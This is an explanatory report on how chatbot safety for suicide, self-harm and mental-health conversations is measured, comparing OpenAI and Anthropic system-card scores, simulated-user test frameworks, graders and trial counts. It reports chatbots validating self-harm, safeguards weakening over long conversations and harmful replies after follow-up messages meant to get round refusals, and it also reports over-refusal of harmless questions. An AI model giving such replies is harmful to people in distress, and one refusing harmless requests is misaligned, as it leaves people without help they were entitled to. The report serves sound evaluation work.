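By August 2026, OpenAI was warning that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. The warning is fair, so nobody can track ChatGPT's progress by copying one number from each card. It is safer to compare models within a single table, and to connect two tables only through a model that appears in both.

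Scores in the November table also vary widely between GPT-5 models. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version, scored 0.466 on mental health, while the October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.944. A user talking to "GPT-5" could have been using a model that failed this test more than nine times as often as the other. On self-harm/intent, the reasoning model did better, scoring 0.959 against 0.893. Judging by these scores, OpenAI's original plan to send people in acute distress to a reasoning model looks sensible for self-harm, but it looks like a mistake for someone with delusions once the October version of Instant was available.

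### Offline tests and live traffic

GPT-5.1 Instant, the new default model in November, did worse than the October model on two of these tests. Its mental-health score was 0.883, down from 0.944, and its emotional-reliance score was 0.945, down from 0.986. OpenAI called both regressions slight, but the failure rate doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. When scores are close to 1, subtracting them from 1 before comparing them is useful because it shows how much the failure rate changed.

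OpenAI launched the model and published some early online measurements alongside the offline results. It had run an A/B test, giving some users the new model and others the old one, and estimated how often each responded badly. In real traffic the new model seemed slightly better on mental health, worse on emotional reliance and about the same on self-harm. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in all three findings.

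An offline evaluation and an online measurement can give different results without either being wrong. OpenAI describes its offline cases as close to a worst case. They are typically very long conversations in which older models have already given bad replies, so the new model has to depart from what appears to be its own earlier behaviour. Online measurements cover real conversations and can pick up changes in how people use the product.

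A/B tests are weak at detecting changes in how a model handles sensitive conversations because bad responses in them are so rare. If 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a test group that sends 10 million messages will produce about 1,000 of them. If the model answers 2% of these badly, the group will get 20 bad replies. Another group using exactly the same model could easily get 28 by chance. A test of that size would miss a modest deterioration and might report one where none existed.

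Neither method is enough by itself to evaluate a safeguard for people in rare emergencies. A hard offline test can reveal a weakness before launch but can't show how many users will encounter it, and an online measurement may need weeks of traffic to become precise. OpenAI says it continues the online measurements after launch. Publishing those later, more precise results would be more useful to outsiders than publishing the early ones.

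### Messages or conversations

For its August 2026 update, OpenAI reported results from what it calls a dynamic benchmark, in which a simulated user talks to the chatbot and reacts to each reply. On self-harm, the previous default model (the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant) scored 0.967. One of its replacements, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.901, and OpenAI described the fall as statistically significant.

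OpenAI grades only the chatbot's final reply in its standard tests, but in its dynamic tests it grades every reply and reports the share that did not break the policy. In the dynamic tests, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the policy, three times the previous model's 3.3%.

A person's chance of encountering a violation would depend on how the violations are spread across conversations. OpenAI does not give the length of the conversations, but if the chatbot replied 20 times in each, it would break the policy about twice per conversation on average. Those violations could all fall in about 10% of conversations, where every reply is bad, or be spread so evenly that every conversation contains at least one. If each reply broke the policy independently of the others, the chance of a clean conversation would be 0.901²⁰, or about 12%, so 88% of conversations would contain a violation. The same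 calculation for the older model gives 49%.

Violations probably cluster in the same conversations, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so 88% is probably too high. But 10% and 88% would call for different responses. If a few conversations went wrong from start to finish, the company could look for what they had in common. Occasional lapses in nearly all conversations would suggest a general weakness in the model. OpenAI has the grades for every message, so it could publish the share of conversations with at least one violation.

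A percentage can be impossible to interpret if the company doesn't say what it counted. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". If 95% of conversations had no violations, that is a good result on a test that OpenAI designed to be hard. But if 95% of replies had no violations, a conversation with 100 independent replies would have less than a 1% chance of being violation-free.

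Other self-harm results in the August 2026 card vary by test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 on the standard test, practically the same as the previous model's 0.937, and 0.987 on a new set of tests for users under 18, up from 0.977. Someone could truthfully report that the new model was better, worse or unchanged on self-harm, depending on which result they cited. The dynamic result deserves the most weight for long conversations, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken there.

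OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses for self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online experiments. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the offline and online results differed. The online finding may well be right, since most users do not behave like an adversarial simulation. But OpenAI published no counts or margins of error with it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the experiment ruled out a tripling of undesirable responses or was too small to detect one.

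The under-18 tests have a similar problem. The new model scored 0.808 on eating disorders, against 0.635 for the June model, yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models on these tests. If that statement covers the 17-point rise, the test must be small. A rough calculation suggests about 50 conversations or fewer for each model. With so few cases, the third decimal place is nearly meaningless, and even a large improvement could be due to chance.

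### How Anthropic's cards differ

Anthropic tests for many of the same failures but reports them differently. The comparison below uses OpenAI's card for August 2026 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published that September.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in simulated conversations | Share of messages that do not break the policy | Share of conversations in which Claude behaved appropriately throughout |
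| What ran | The model without system-level safeguards | The model alone, then the model with the Claude app's system prompt |
| Margins of error | None in the mental-health tables | Beside most scores |
| Refusals of harmless questions about self-harm | No separate score | A separate score |

Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user in simulated conversations. In those about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% of the time (±14 points) without a system prompt and 94% of the time (±7 points) with a near-final version of the Claude app's system prompt. On single risky messages, it scored 99.3% without the prompt and 100% with it.

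The 94% figure is closer to what people get in the Claude app, though the test behind it still left out some of the app's protections. The 60% figure is more relevant to people using another company's app that was built on Claude without added safety instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to add their own safeguards, but users cannot easily tell whether they have.

Anthropic's 60% and OpenAI's 0.901 are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of conversations without a violation and the second is the share of messages. If each conversation has 20 replies and violations are independent, as assumed earlier, Anthropic's figure converts to 97.5% of messages and OpenAI's to 12% of conversations. Even the converted figures don't show whether Claude or ChatGPT is safer, because the companies also used different simulated users, rules and graders.

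Readers can use Anthropic's margins of error to estimate how many conversations a score is based on. If these are the usual 95% margins, they are about the size that 45 to 50 conversations would produce. Claude Fable 5, the previous model in the series, scored 100% with the system prompt, so the drop to 94% amounts to about three conversations. Even 50 conversations without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 6%.

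Fable 5 is an example of a system prompt making up for a weakness in the model. In its system card, Anthropic acknowledged "some regressions" in the model's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the Claude app's system prompt had largely dealt with the problems there and in child safety. Scores that Anthropic published in September support this for suicide and self-harm. The model scored 58% without the prompt and 100% with it. But the prompt does not automatically apply to other companies' apps, and Anthropic can rewrite it without releasing a new model. Testers therefore have to record the prompt as well as the model.

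Anthropic also describes the failures behind its percentages. Its reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping and sometimes endorsed users' fears about seeking help. Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt before launch and says these partially solved the problem. An outsider might ask whether the 94% came from the same scenarios that guided those instructions. If it did, the score would probably be higher than on new scenarios.

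A chatbot could avoid nearly every violation by refusing to discuss suicide at all, but it would then also turn away a worried parent or a student writing about prevention. The separate score for refusals helps readers spot this problem. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless questions about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, and 0.45% of them with it. At least on Anthropic's questions, the prompt seems to have improved safety a lot while adding very few refusals.

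Results also vary with the type of test. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.7% of single messages involving clear risk. The rate was 78% in longer simulated conversations, and 73% when the model had to continue real conversations that users had shared, some of which older models had handled badly. The failure rate on the last test was about 20 times the rate on the first. A company could quote the 98.7% accurately and still give a false impression of how Claude behaves late in a difficult conversation.

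The larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% on the longer simulated conversations, also without a system prompt, while Fable 5.1 scored 60%. Readers cannot tell how much of that 26-point gap comes from a change in Claude and how much from a change in the test. Anthropic says that earlier models' scores shift with routine updates to its evaluations, and the September table does not include Opus 4.5 or any other model from the earlier table.

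### The newest cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, renames the not_unsafe metric "safe completion rate". OpenAI now counts the model's actions as well as its replies, so the new scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

OpenAI also tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the danger. It ran the tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that brings together warning signs from several conversations, and reported significant gains on every set. This is a good design because the difference between the results shows what the safeguard adds. Anthropic's two columns allow the same comparison for a system prompt.

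Later in September, OpenAI added results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It found no statistically significant differences from their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the dynamic mental-health tests. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score had fallen in August. If OpenAI used the August version as the baseline, GPT-6 Sol had not clearly regained the June level. A company could report "no significant change" in every card while the scores slowly got worse, so it helps to keep an older model in the table for comparison.

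Cards can also change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. It recorded the correction in a change log at the top of the page.

Scores also go out of date quickly. The 60% and 94% are Fable 5.1's scores and don't directly measure its successor, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new version came with its own system card, which Mowshowitz reviewed two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

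Readers can also easily miss results that a company has published. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary released the same day as Astra, contains no mental-health score. A reporter who read only that page might conclude that OpenAI had not tested for these failures, but the full card has a section on self-harm and its appendix covers the dynamic mental-health tests. It is worth checking the full card, the appendices and any later addendum before writing that a company publishes no such results.

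## Designing a test of the chatbot's answers

Outside testers can choose their own conversations, settings and grader, using the same access as any customer. They should settle the exact wording of the claim and its pass mark before sending the first message. Otherwise they could too easily shift the standard after seeing the replies, and pass a disappointing one or fail a decent one.

### Choosing the product and the account

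Most people use a chatbot through an app or website, while developers use a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send messages to the model. Testing through the API is much easier, because a script can send thousands of messages overnight, whereas someone testing the app may have to copy every reply by hand. But an API request normally goes to the model without the app's system prompt, and no hotline banner appears beside the reply.

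In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API. Their tests covered general knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery, but not mental health. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap between app and API was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Neither adding publicly circulated system prompts nor changing the API's settings reliably closed the gap.

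The difference can be far larger in conversations about distress. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with simulated users who had delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. The ratio is imprecise because each condition had only 14 conversations, but a tester who used only the API would have badly misjudged the app. GPT-5 differed less and behaved somewhat worse in the app, so testers can't correct an API score by adding a fixed amount. Checking a claim about ChatGPT therefore requires testing the ChatGPT app. Testers can use the API to rehearse that test, or to check what other companies' apps receive when they build on the model.

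A fresh account makes a test easier to repeat because no earlier chats can influence the replies. Wang and colleagues created new accounts on the same plan for each company, turned off memory, and opened a new browser profile for every trial and a new chat for every prompt. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats and acknowledged that this kept them from studying the effects of memory. This limitation matters because many people in distress have months of history with a chatbot. A test of OpenAI's safety summaries needs both fresh accounts and accounts with that kind of history.

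Free and paying users may get different models, so the tester should use whichever plan the claim covers, or test both.

### Writing the conversations

Single prompts are quick to run and make it simple to compare two models. But according to Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, other chatbots share the weakness in long exchanges that OpenAI has admitted. A test should therefore include both single prompts and long conversations, and grade each reply as well as the whole conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so most near the end. A single score for each conversation would have hidden this difference. Their conversations lasted 20 turns, a small fraction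 of the 300 hours Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT, so even a perfect result at that length would leave much of the risk untested.

The test also needs a script, a person or a model to play the user. A script sends the same messages every time, which suits a before-and-after comparison, but its later messages may make no sense after the chatbot's replies. Human testers can respond naturally, but they are slow and expensive, and pretending to be suicidal for hours may be bad for them. A model can play hundreds of users cheaply, but it may not be convincing.

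Several recent papers give reasons for caution about testing with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which simulated users were too predictable, cooperative and well organised. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulated users gave more uniformly positive feedback. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that tests with simulators give poor estimates of how an assistant performs with real people.

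None of this work was about suicide, but cooperative simulated users seem a particular problem in tests on that subject. A simulated teenager who answers every question clearly is an easier test than a real one, who may hint at a plan, deny it when asked and then change the subject. A sensible compromise is to use scripts for comparisons and simulated users for variety, and to have trained people run a few conversations to check the simulation.

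The test also needs harmless control prompts, such as a request for national suicide statistics or for advice on supporting a friend, to identify a chatbot that scores well only by refusing to answer.

### How two simulated-user frameworks work

Two frameworks automate most of this work. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, built mainly by staff at the mental-health company Spring Health. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, which covers a wider range of conditions.

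VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL both begin with personas, written descriptions of the people a model will play. VERA-MH has 100, and clinicians set the mix at 30 people at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk, who serve as controls. The developers assigned other traits at random, including age, social isolation and how openly the person talks about suicide, and clinicians checked the results. SIM-VAIL has 30 personas and no healthy controls. Each persona combines one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as persuading the chatbot that serious symptoms are nothing to worry about.

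A model then plays each persona, reading the chatbot's latest reply before writing the next message. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time, described their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers changed the instructions, and now also tell the simulated users to leave when the chatbot stops being useful. They recommend two conversations per persona, each with at most 30 turns. SIM-VAIL's developers ran every persona three times against nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most 10 turns each. They told the simulated users to push for a particular kind of bad reply, but barred them from asking for step-by-step self-harm instructions. The results show how chatbots respond when users push for bad replies, but do not measure how often ordinary users get them.

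VERA-MH's grading model answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, held a supportive conversation and respected the limits of an AI. In each area, the questions about the most serious failures come first. If the grader finds a failure, it records the rating and moves to the next area, so a reader can see which failure determined the rating. SIM-VAIL's grading model gives scores from 1 to 10 on 39 scales, 13 of which concern mental-health risk. It scores both individual replies and whole conversations.

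VERA-MH reports the share of relevant conversations that received each rating in each of the five areas. The lack of an overall score makes chatbots harder to rank, but it keeps a warm tone from offsetting a missed warning. SIM-VAIL averages the scores by persona, chatbot and turn, which shows for whom and when the replies get worse. Anyone using averages should also report the number of very bad conversations, because a few of them barely change an average.

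Belli and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one company's chatbot at about $220 in May 2026, so a newspaper or small charity could afford it. But both frameworks use the API, so neither can check a hotline banner or anything else that happens outside the text of the reply.

The last step is to check the grading model against clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for VERA-MH. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations from an earlier version with ten personas. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the main grading model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

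Those are good results, but the grading models still missed some of the worst replies. When the consensus was that a chatbot's behaviour had high potential for harm, the four models tested agreed in only 77% to 85% of cases. If a chatbot failed 20% of the time, such a grader would catch failures in only about 15% to 17% of all cases. The simulated users were less convincing than the grading. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication style at a median of 3 out of 5, and their openness about suicide matched the persona's instructions only 36.5% of the time.

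People have checked SIM-VAIL's grading less. One psychiatrist, who is also a lead author, reviewed a random 15% of the conversations. In another check, the grader almost perfectly separated replies that a model had written to be very good from those written to be very bad, but borderline replies are harder to grade. The results may also favor Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was rated the least concerning chatbot, because Claude models played the users and did the main grading. When GPT-5.2 regraded the conversations, its scores correlated closely with the originals (0.9). That makes a biased grader less likely, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 may still have done well because it was talking to a copy of itself.

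### Choosing a grader

Clinicians may not agree on how to rate a chatbot's answers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies using the same instructions. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the quality being rated, below the common minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had coherent but different ideas of good care. For example, one approach was to put immediate safety first, while another was to give more weight to keeping the person engaged. Averaging their ratings might therefore produce a standard that none of them holds.

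The clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed with each other much more, although the two studies used different statistics. They answered specific questions, which probably helps a good deal, but they also trained together, received ongoing feedback and all worked for Spring Health.

Lay graders are better at recording plain facts, such as whether a banner appeared, than at making judgements. When research assistants graded the conversations for Kirgis and colleagues, their scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41.

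Grading models are cheap and very consistent, but they can make the same mistake repeatedly. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), an early version of the VERA-MH grader gave its top rating, "Best Practice", in 88% of cases, against 46% for clinicians. Without the clinicians' ratings, its developers would have thought the chatbots much safer than the clinicians did.

A tester with a small budget could use a model to grade every reply and pay two clinicians to independently grade a random sample, including replies the model passed. The clinicians should not know which chatbot wrote a reply or whether it came before or after an update. Ideally, the grading model should come from a different company than the chatbot.

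### How many trials are enough

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, after zero failures the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of trials. For scale, 1% of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's suicide estimate is 12,000 people.

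The rule works only if the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one prompt are not. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues put six very high-risk questions to GPT-5.1, 100 times each. It answered directly about 82 times, and 81 of those answers were to the same question. Treating the runs as 600 independent trials gives a rate of 13.7%, plus or minus 2.8 points. That margin is much too narrow, because the result depends almost entirely on whether the test includes that one question. A fairer method, called bootstrapping, is to draw six questions at random from the original six, allowing repeats, then recalculate the rate, and to do this many times. Here it gives a range from about 0% to 41%.

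A formula gives the approximate number of independent trials that a repeated test is worth:

> effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per prompt, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With 30 prompts, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent runs. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

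Repeating a prompt is still useful for finding out whether it fails always, sometimes or never. A prompt that fails 2% of the time will probably pass a single run, but 100 runs have an 87% chance of producing at least one failure. For the same number of runs, 200 prompts run three times each usually give a better estimate of the chatbot's overall performance than six prompts run 100 times each.

For a before-and-after comparison, the tester should use the same scenarios both times. For example, a tester might run 200 scenarios once before an update and once after it, and find that failures drop from 30 (15%) to 16 (8%). In this example, 18 scenarios that failed before now pass, and 4 that passed before now fail. The improvement is (18 − 4)/200, or 7 points, with a standard error of √(18 + 4 − 14²/200)/200, or about 2.3 points. The 95% interval is therefore 2.5 to 11.5 points. With different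 scenarios each time, the interval would be wider, from 0.8 to 13.2 points.

If each scenario is run several times, the tester can calculate the interval by bootstrapping. The tester draws scenarios at random, keeping all of each scenario's before and after runs together, calculates the difference, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Wang and colleagues used this method to compare how consistent the apps and the APIs were.

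Outsiders mostly can't detect small changes in rare failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 independent conversations before the change and another 2,300 after it. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 messages every three hours. At that pace, 4,600 conversations of 20 messages would take about 11 weeks, and the company might well have changed the model again by then.

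### Test sets compared with 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* compares published test sets with real use. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support. The researchers reran four test sets on Ash and three OpenAI models, repeating each prompt 100 times, and then audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. For the test sets, they used the OpenAI models through the API and switched off Ash's separate suicide and self-harm classifier. The table gives the main results on suicide and self-harm, as graded by GPT-4o.

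| Test | What the grader counted | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions about suicide | Direct answers | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |
| 10 prompts on suicide and self-harm | Harmful replies | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| The same 10, after a follow-up message meant to weaken refusals | Harmful replies | 10% | 13% | 54% | 23% |
| Plainly unsafe requests | Unsafe replies | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
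| Multi-turn attempt to get round safeguards, suicide scenario | Unsafe replies | 0.09% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies to 44% of one set of prompts and no unsafe replies to another. A journalist who used only one set could have called the model dangerous or nearly perfect, depending on which one.

In their abstract, Stamatis and colleagues present Ash's low rate of direct answers as evidence that it produces less "enabling or harmful content". But some of the 30 questions are harmless. On the four that clinicians had rated lowest in risk, about things like public statistics, the OpenAI models answered directly every time and Ash did so 5% of the time. A therapy app may have reasons to redirect such questions, but refusing to give a statistic doesn't make anyone safer. On the six most dangerous questions, Ash, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each answered directly in at most 0.2% of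 runs. Ash's clearest advantage was on the next five most dangerous questions, which it never answered directly and the OpenAI models answered directly 34% to 79% of the time.

Some of the significance tests for GPT-5.2 are also inconsistent with the published counts. For example, the paper lists 84 harmful replies in 1,000 for Ash and 540 in 1,000 for GPT-5.2 on eating disorders. Those counts give a chi-squared value of about 484, but the paper reports 847, so either the counts or the test must be wrong.

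For the audit, the researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had opted in. They ran a screening model on each conversation four times to detect suicide or self-harm risk. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the screening model had flagged and the app's own classifier had missed.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
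| Screening rule | At least 1 flag in 4 readings | At least 3 flags in 4 readings |
| Conversations that met it | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Risk confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three misses involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. In one, the user mentioned self-harm only in the last message, with an abbreviation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but did not name a hotline.

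The researchers report the three misses as 0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of those flagged, but the failure rate for people at risk should be calculated only from conversations with real risk. The audit found at most 536 of these, counting the 80 that psychologists confirmed and the 456 that the classifier caught but nobody reviewed. Three misses in 536 is 0.56%, and the rate would be higher if some of the 456 were false alarms.

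Psychologists read none of the roughly 19,200 conversations that the screening model did not flag, so there could be more misses among them. The researchers accept that their estimate is a lower bound. Reading a random sample would help, but even if psychologists read 300 of these conversations and found no misses, the true rate could still be 1%, or 192 missed conversations. The December result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the stricter screening rule sent fewer doubtful cases to the psychologists.

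Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failure rates were far higher on the test sets than in real use. The reported rates do differ in that way, but they count different kinds of failure. On the test sets, a failure was a harmful or direct answer to a difficult prompt, with the classifier off. In the audit of ordinary conversations, the classifier was on and a failure was a missing crisis resource, so a reply that named a hotline and also said something harmful would have passed.

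The audit provides a stronger reason to test the whole product. The classifier missed 80 of the at-risk conversations, or at least about 15%, but the chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Testing either part alone would not have shown this. The audit also found language that test authors are unlikely to invent, such as one user's private code of shapes and colours. The authors' ties to Slingshot AI don't invalidate these findings, but an outsider would need the company's logs to repeat the audit, and the results don't show how ChatGPT or Claude perform in real use.

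### How a test goes wrong

| Problem | Sign | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model tier | Results differ between accounts or change after heavy use | Log the plan and the displayed model for every conversation |
| Unrealistic prompts | Clinicians easily pick out the simulated users, or every chatbot scores close to 100% | Compare the prompts with real conversations shared by consent |
| Grader rewards stock phrases | Adding a hotline number to a bad reply turns a fail into a pass | Plant such replies among those being graded |
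| Silent update during the test | Replies to a fixed set of prompts change on one date and stay changed | Rerun that set every day |
| Leftover memory | Later chats on an account are more cautious than earlier ones | Start each trial from the same account history |

Someone has to read the transcripts to notice unrealistic conversations, which can be hard to spot in a spreadsheet. In one conversation run by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user phoned a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at hospital, apparently typing to ChatGPT throughout, and ChatGPT responded positively.

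Stock phrases are a problem for human graders too. Stamatis and colleagues warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline number, but they came close to doing so in their own audit. They counted as a miss the conversation in which Ash persuaded someone to seek human support.

The clearest sign of a silent update comes from GPT-5's API. In August 2025, the SpiralBench test found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same scenarios under the same model name in early October, the ratio had reversed. This may be because OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. The model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", refers to whatever version is current. A name with a date in it is safer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model hasn't changed.

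When comparing two products or settings, testers can run both at the same time. Wang and colleagues prepared each prompt in every app and API session, then submitted them all within seconds, so an update was unlikely to happen partway through a comparison. A before-and-after test can't be run this way, so it depends more on the daily control prompts and a careful log. Besides the details already recorded with the claim, the log should include the app version, the account settings and a timed screenshot of each reply.

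### Ethics and terms of service

Testers should not recruit people in crisis to find out whether a chatbot fails them. They can use simulated users instead. Using real conversations requires informed consent. The Ash audit used de-identified transcripts and had approval from an ethics board at New York University.

Graders need protection as well, since they may read about suicide for days. Bentley and colleagues gave their graders access to mental-health support. Testers can also limit each grader's reading hours and let graders drop out without giving a reason.

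Testers should restrict access to dangerous replies and send copies privately to the company. They should publish the failure rates, the types of prompt, the grading questions and the number of trials, but not those replies. Withholding some prompts makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass the test. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company could tune a chatbot to VERA-MH's public personas. Withholding prompts also means that fewer people can repeat the test, so testers should let other qualified researchers see them.

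Tests in a live app can affect real users. OpenAI has people review some of the conversations its systems flag, and a large batch of invented emergencies could take up time the reviewers need for real ones. Testers should rehearse through the API, then run only as many conversations in the app as they need for statistically reliable results.

Testers should also read the terms of service before automating anything, because a company may allow scripts on its API but not in its app. Wang and colleagues kept to a fixed rate and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. This reduces the load on the service but doesn't give testers permission to automate, and whether they have any legal protection is a separate question. Where the terms forbid automation, people can still type the messages by hand, which limits the test to a few hundred conversations at most.

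## What outside tests found, and why they differ from company scores

In outside tests, the leading chatbots have mostly refused to answer the most dangerous direct questions about suicide. They have been less reliable at showing crisis resources, and have done worst on eating disorders, drugs and requests reworded after a refusal. The companies' own scores for similar conversations are usually much better.

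### Direct questions about suicide

In October 2024, researchers from the RAND research institute, Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 30 questions about suicide, asking each model every question 100 times. They reached the models through cloud services for developers and recorded whether each response answered the question directly. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, no model directly answered any question that the researchers had rated as very high risk. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered the very-low-risk ones.

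The results were worse in the middle of the scale. OpenAI's model answered high-risk questions directly in 78% of runs and low-risk ones in 73%, so it hardly distinguished between them. It also tended to avoid direct answers to people looking for help, even when they only asked about good online resources for suicidal thoughts. Gemini was less likely to answer any question about suicide directly, whatever the risk, which would have looked like a success on a test made up only of dangerous questions.

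When the study came out on 26 August 2025, its results were ten months old and GPT-5 had become ChatGPT's default model. The study is now mainly useful as a baseline.

*Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 paper in JMIR Mental Health by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, compared five newer or similar models on a much larger set of messages. The 2,044 messages came from public datasets that included counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. The researchers sent each message to each model three times without added instructions, and GPT-4o mini graded the 30,660 responses from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

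GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, and DeepSeek-V3.2 very rarely gave harmful responses. GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and xAI's Grok 4 Fast did so markedly more often. OpenAI's August 2025 model, GPT-5 nano, did much better than its July 2024 model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was also the grader, but its own replies got one of the poorer results, so its accuracy is a bigger concern than bias in its own favor. Its grades came within one point of the human ratings on a five-point scale 84% of the time, so about one in six differed from the human ratings by at least two points. The two human raters came within one point of each other 95% of the time.

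The paper offers little evidence about ChatGPT as most people use it. GPT-5 nano was not ChatGPT's default model, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used no conversation history, so they could not see whether safeguards weakened over time. A model labelled about 60% of the messages as showing no crisis, which left 380 about suicidal thoughts and 139 about self-harm. Even so, the researchers found that every model they tested handled indirect signs of risk poorly and often gave stock replies that didn't fit what the person had written.

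The best outside evidence of improvement comes from Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University, who had earlier found a severe lack of safeguards on suicide and self-harm. They have since tested eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in hundreds of conversations. Most of the chatbots withstood repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on those two topics, according to Northeastern's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*.

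### Crisis banners and referrals

A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request and still fail to offer a crisis referral. The most detailed outside test of referrals examined ChatGPT Health, a medical feature that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine less than seven weeks later, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 short case descriptions, gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each and asked how urgently the patient needed care. Three physicians had decided the right answers.

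One case described a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. The "Help is available" banner appeared with none of the 16 responses when the description included normal laboratory results, but with all 16 when the researchers removed those results. They then added more cases of suicidal thinking, for a total of 14 descriptions and 224 responses. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions.

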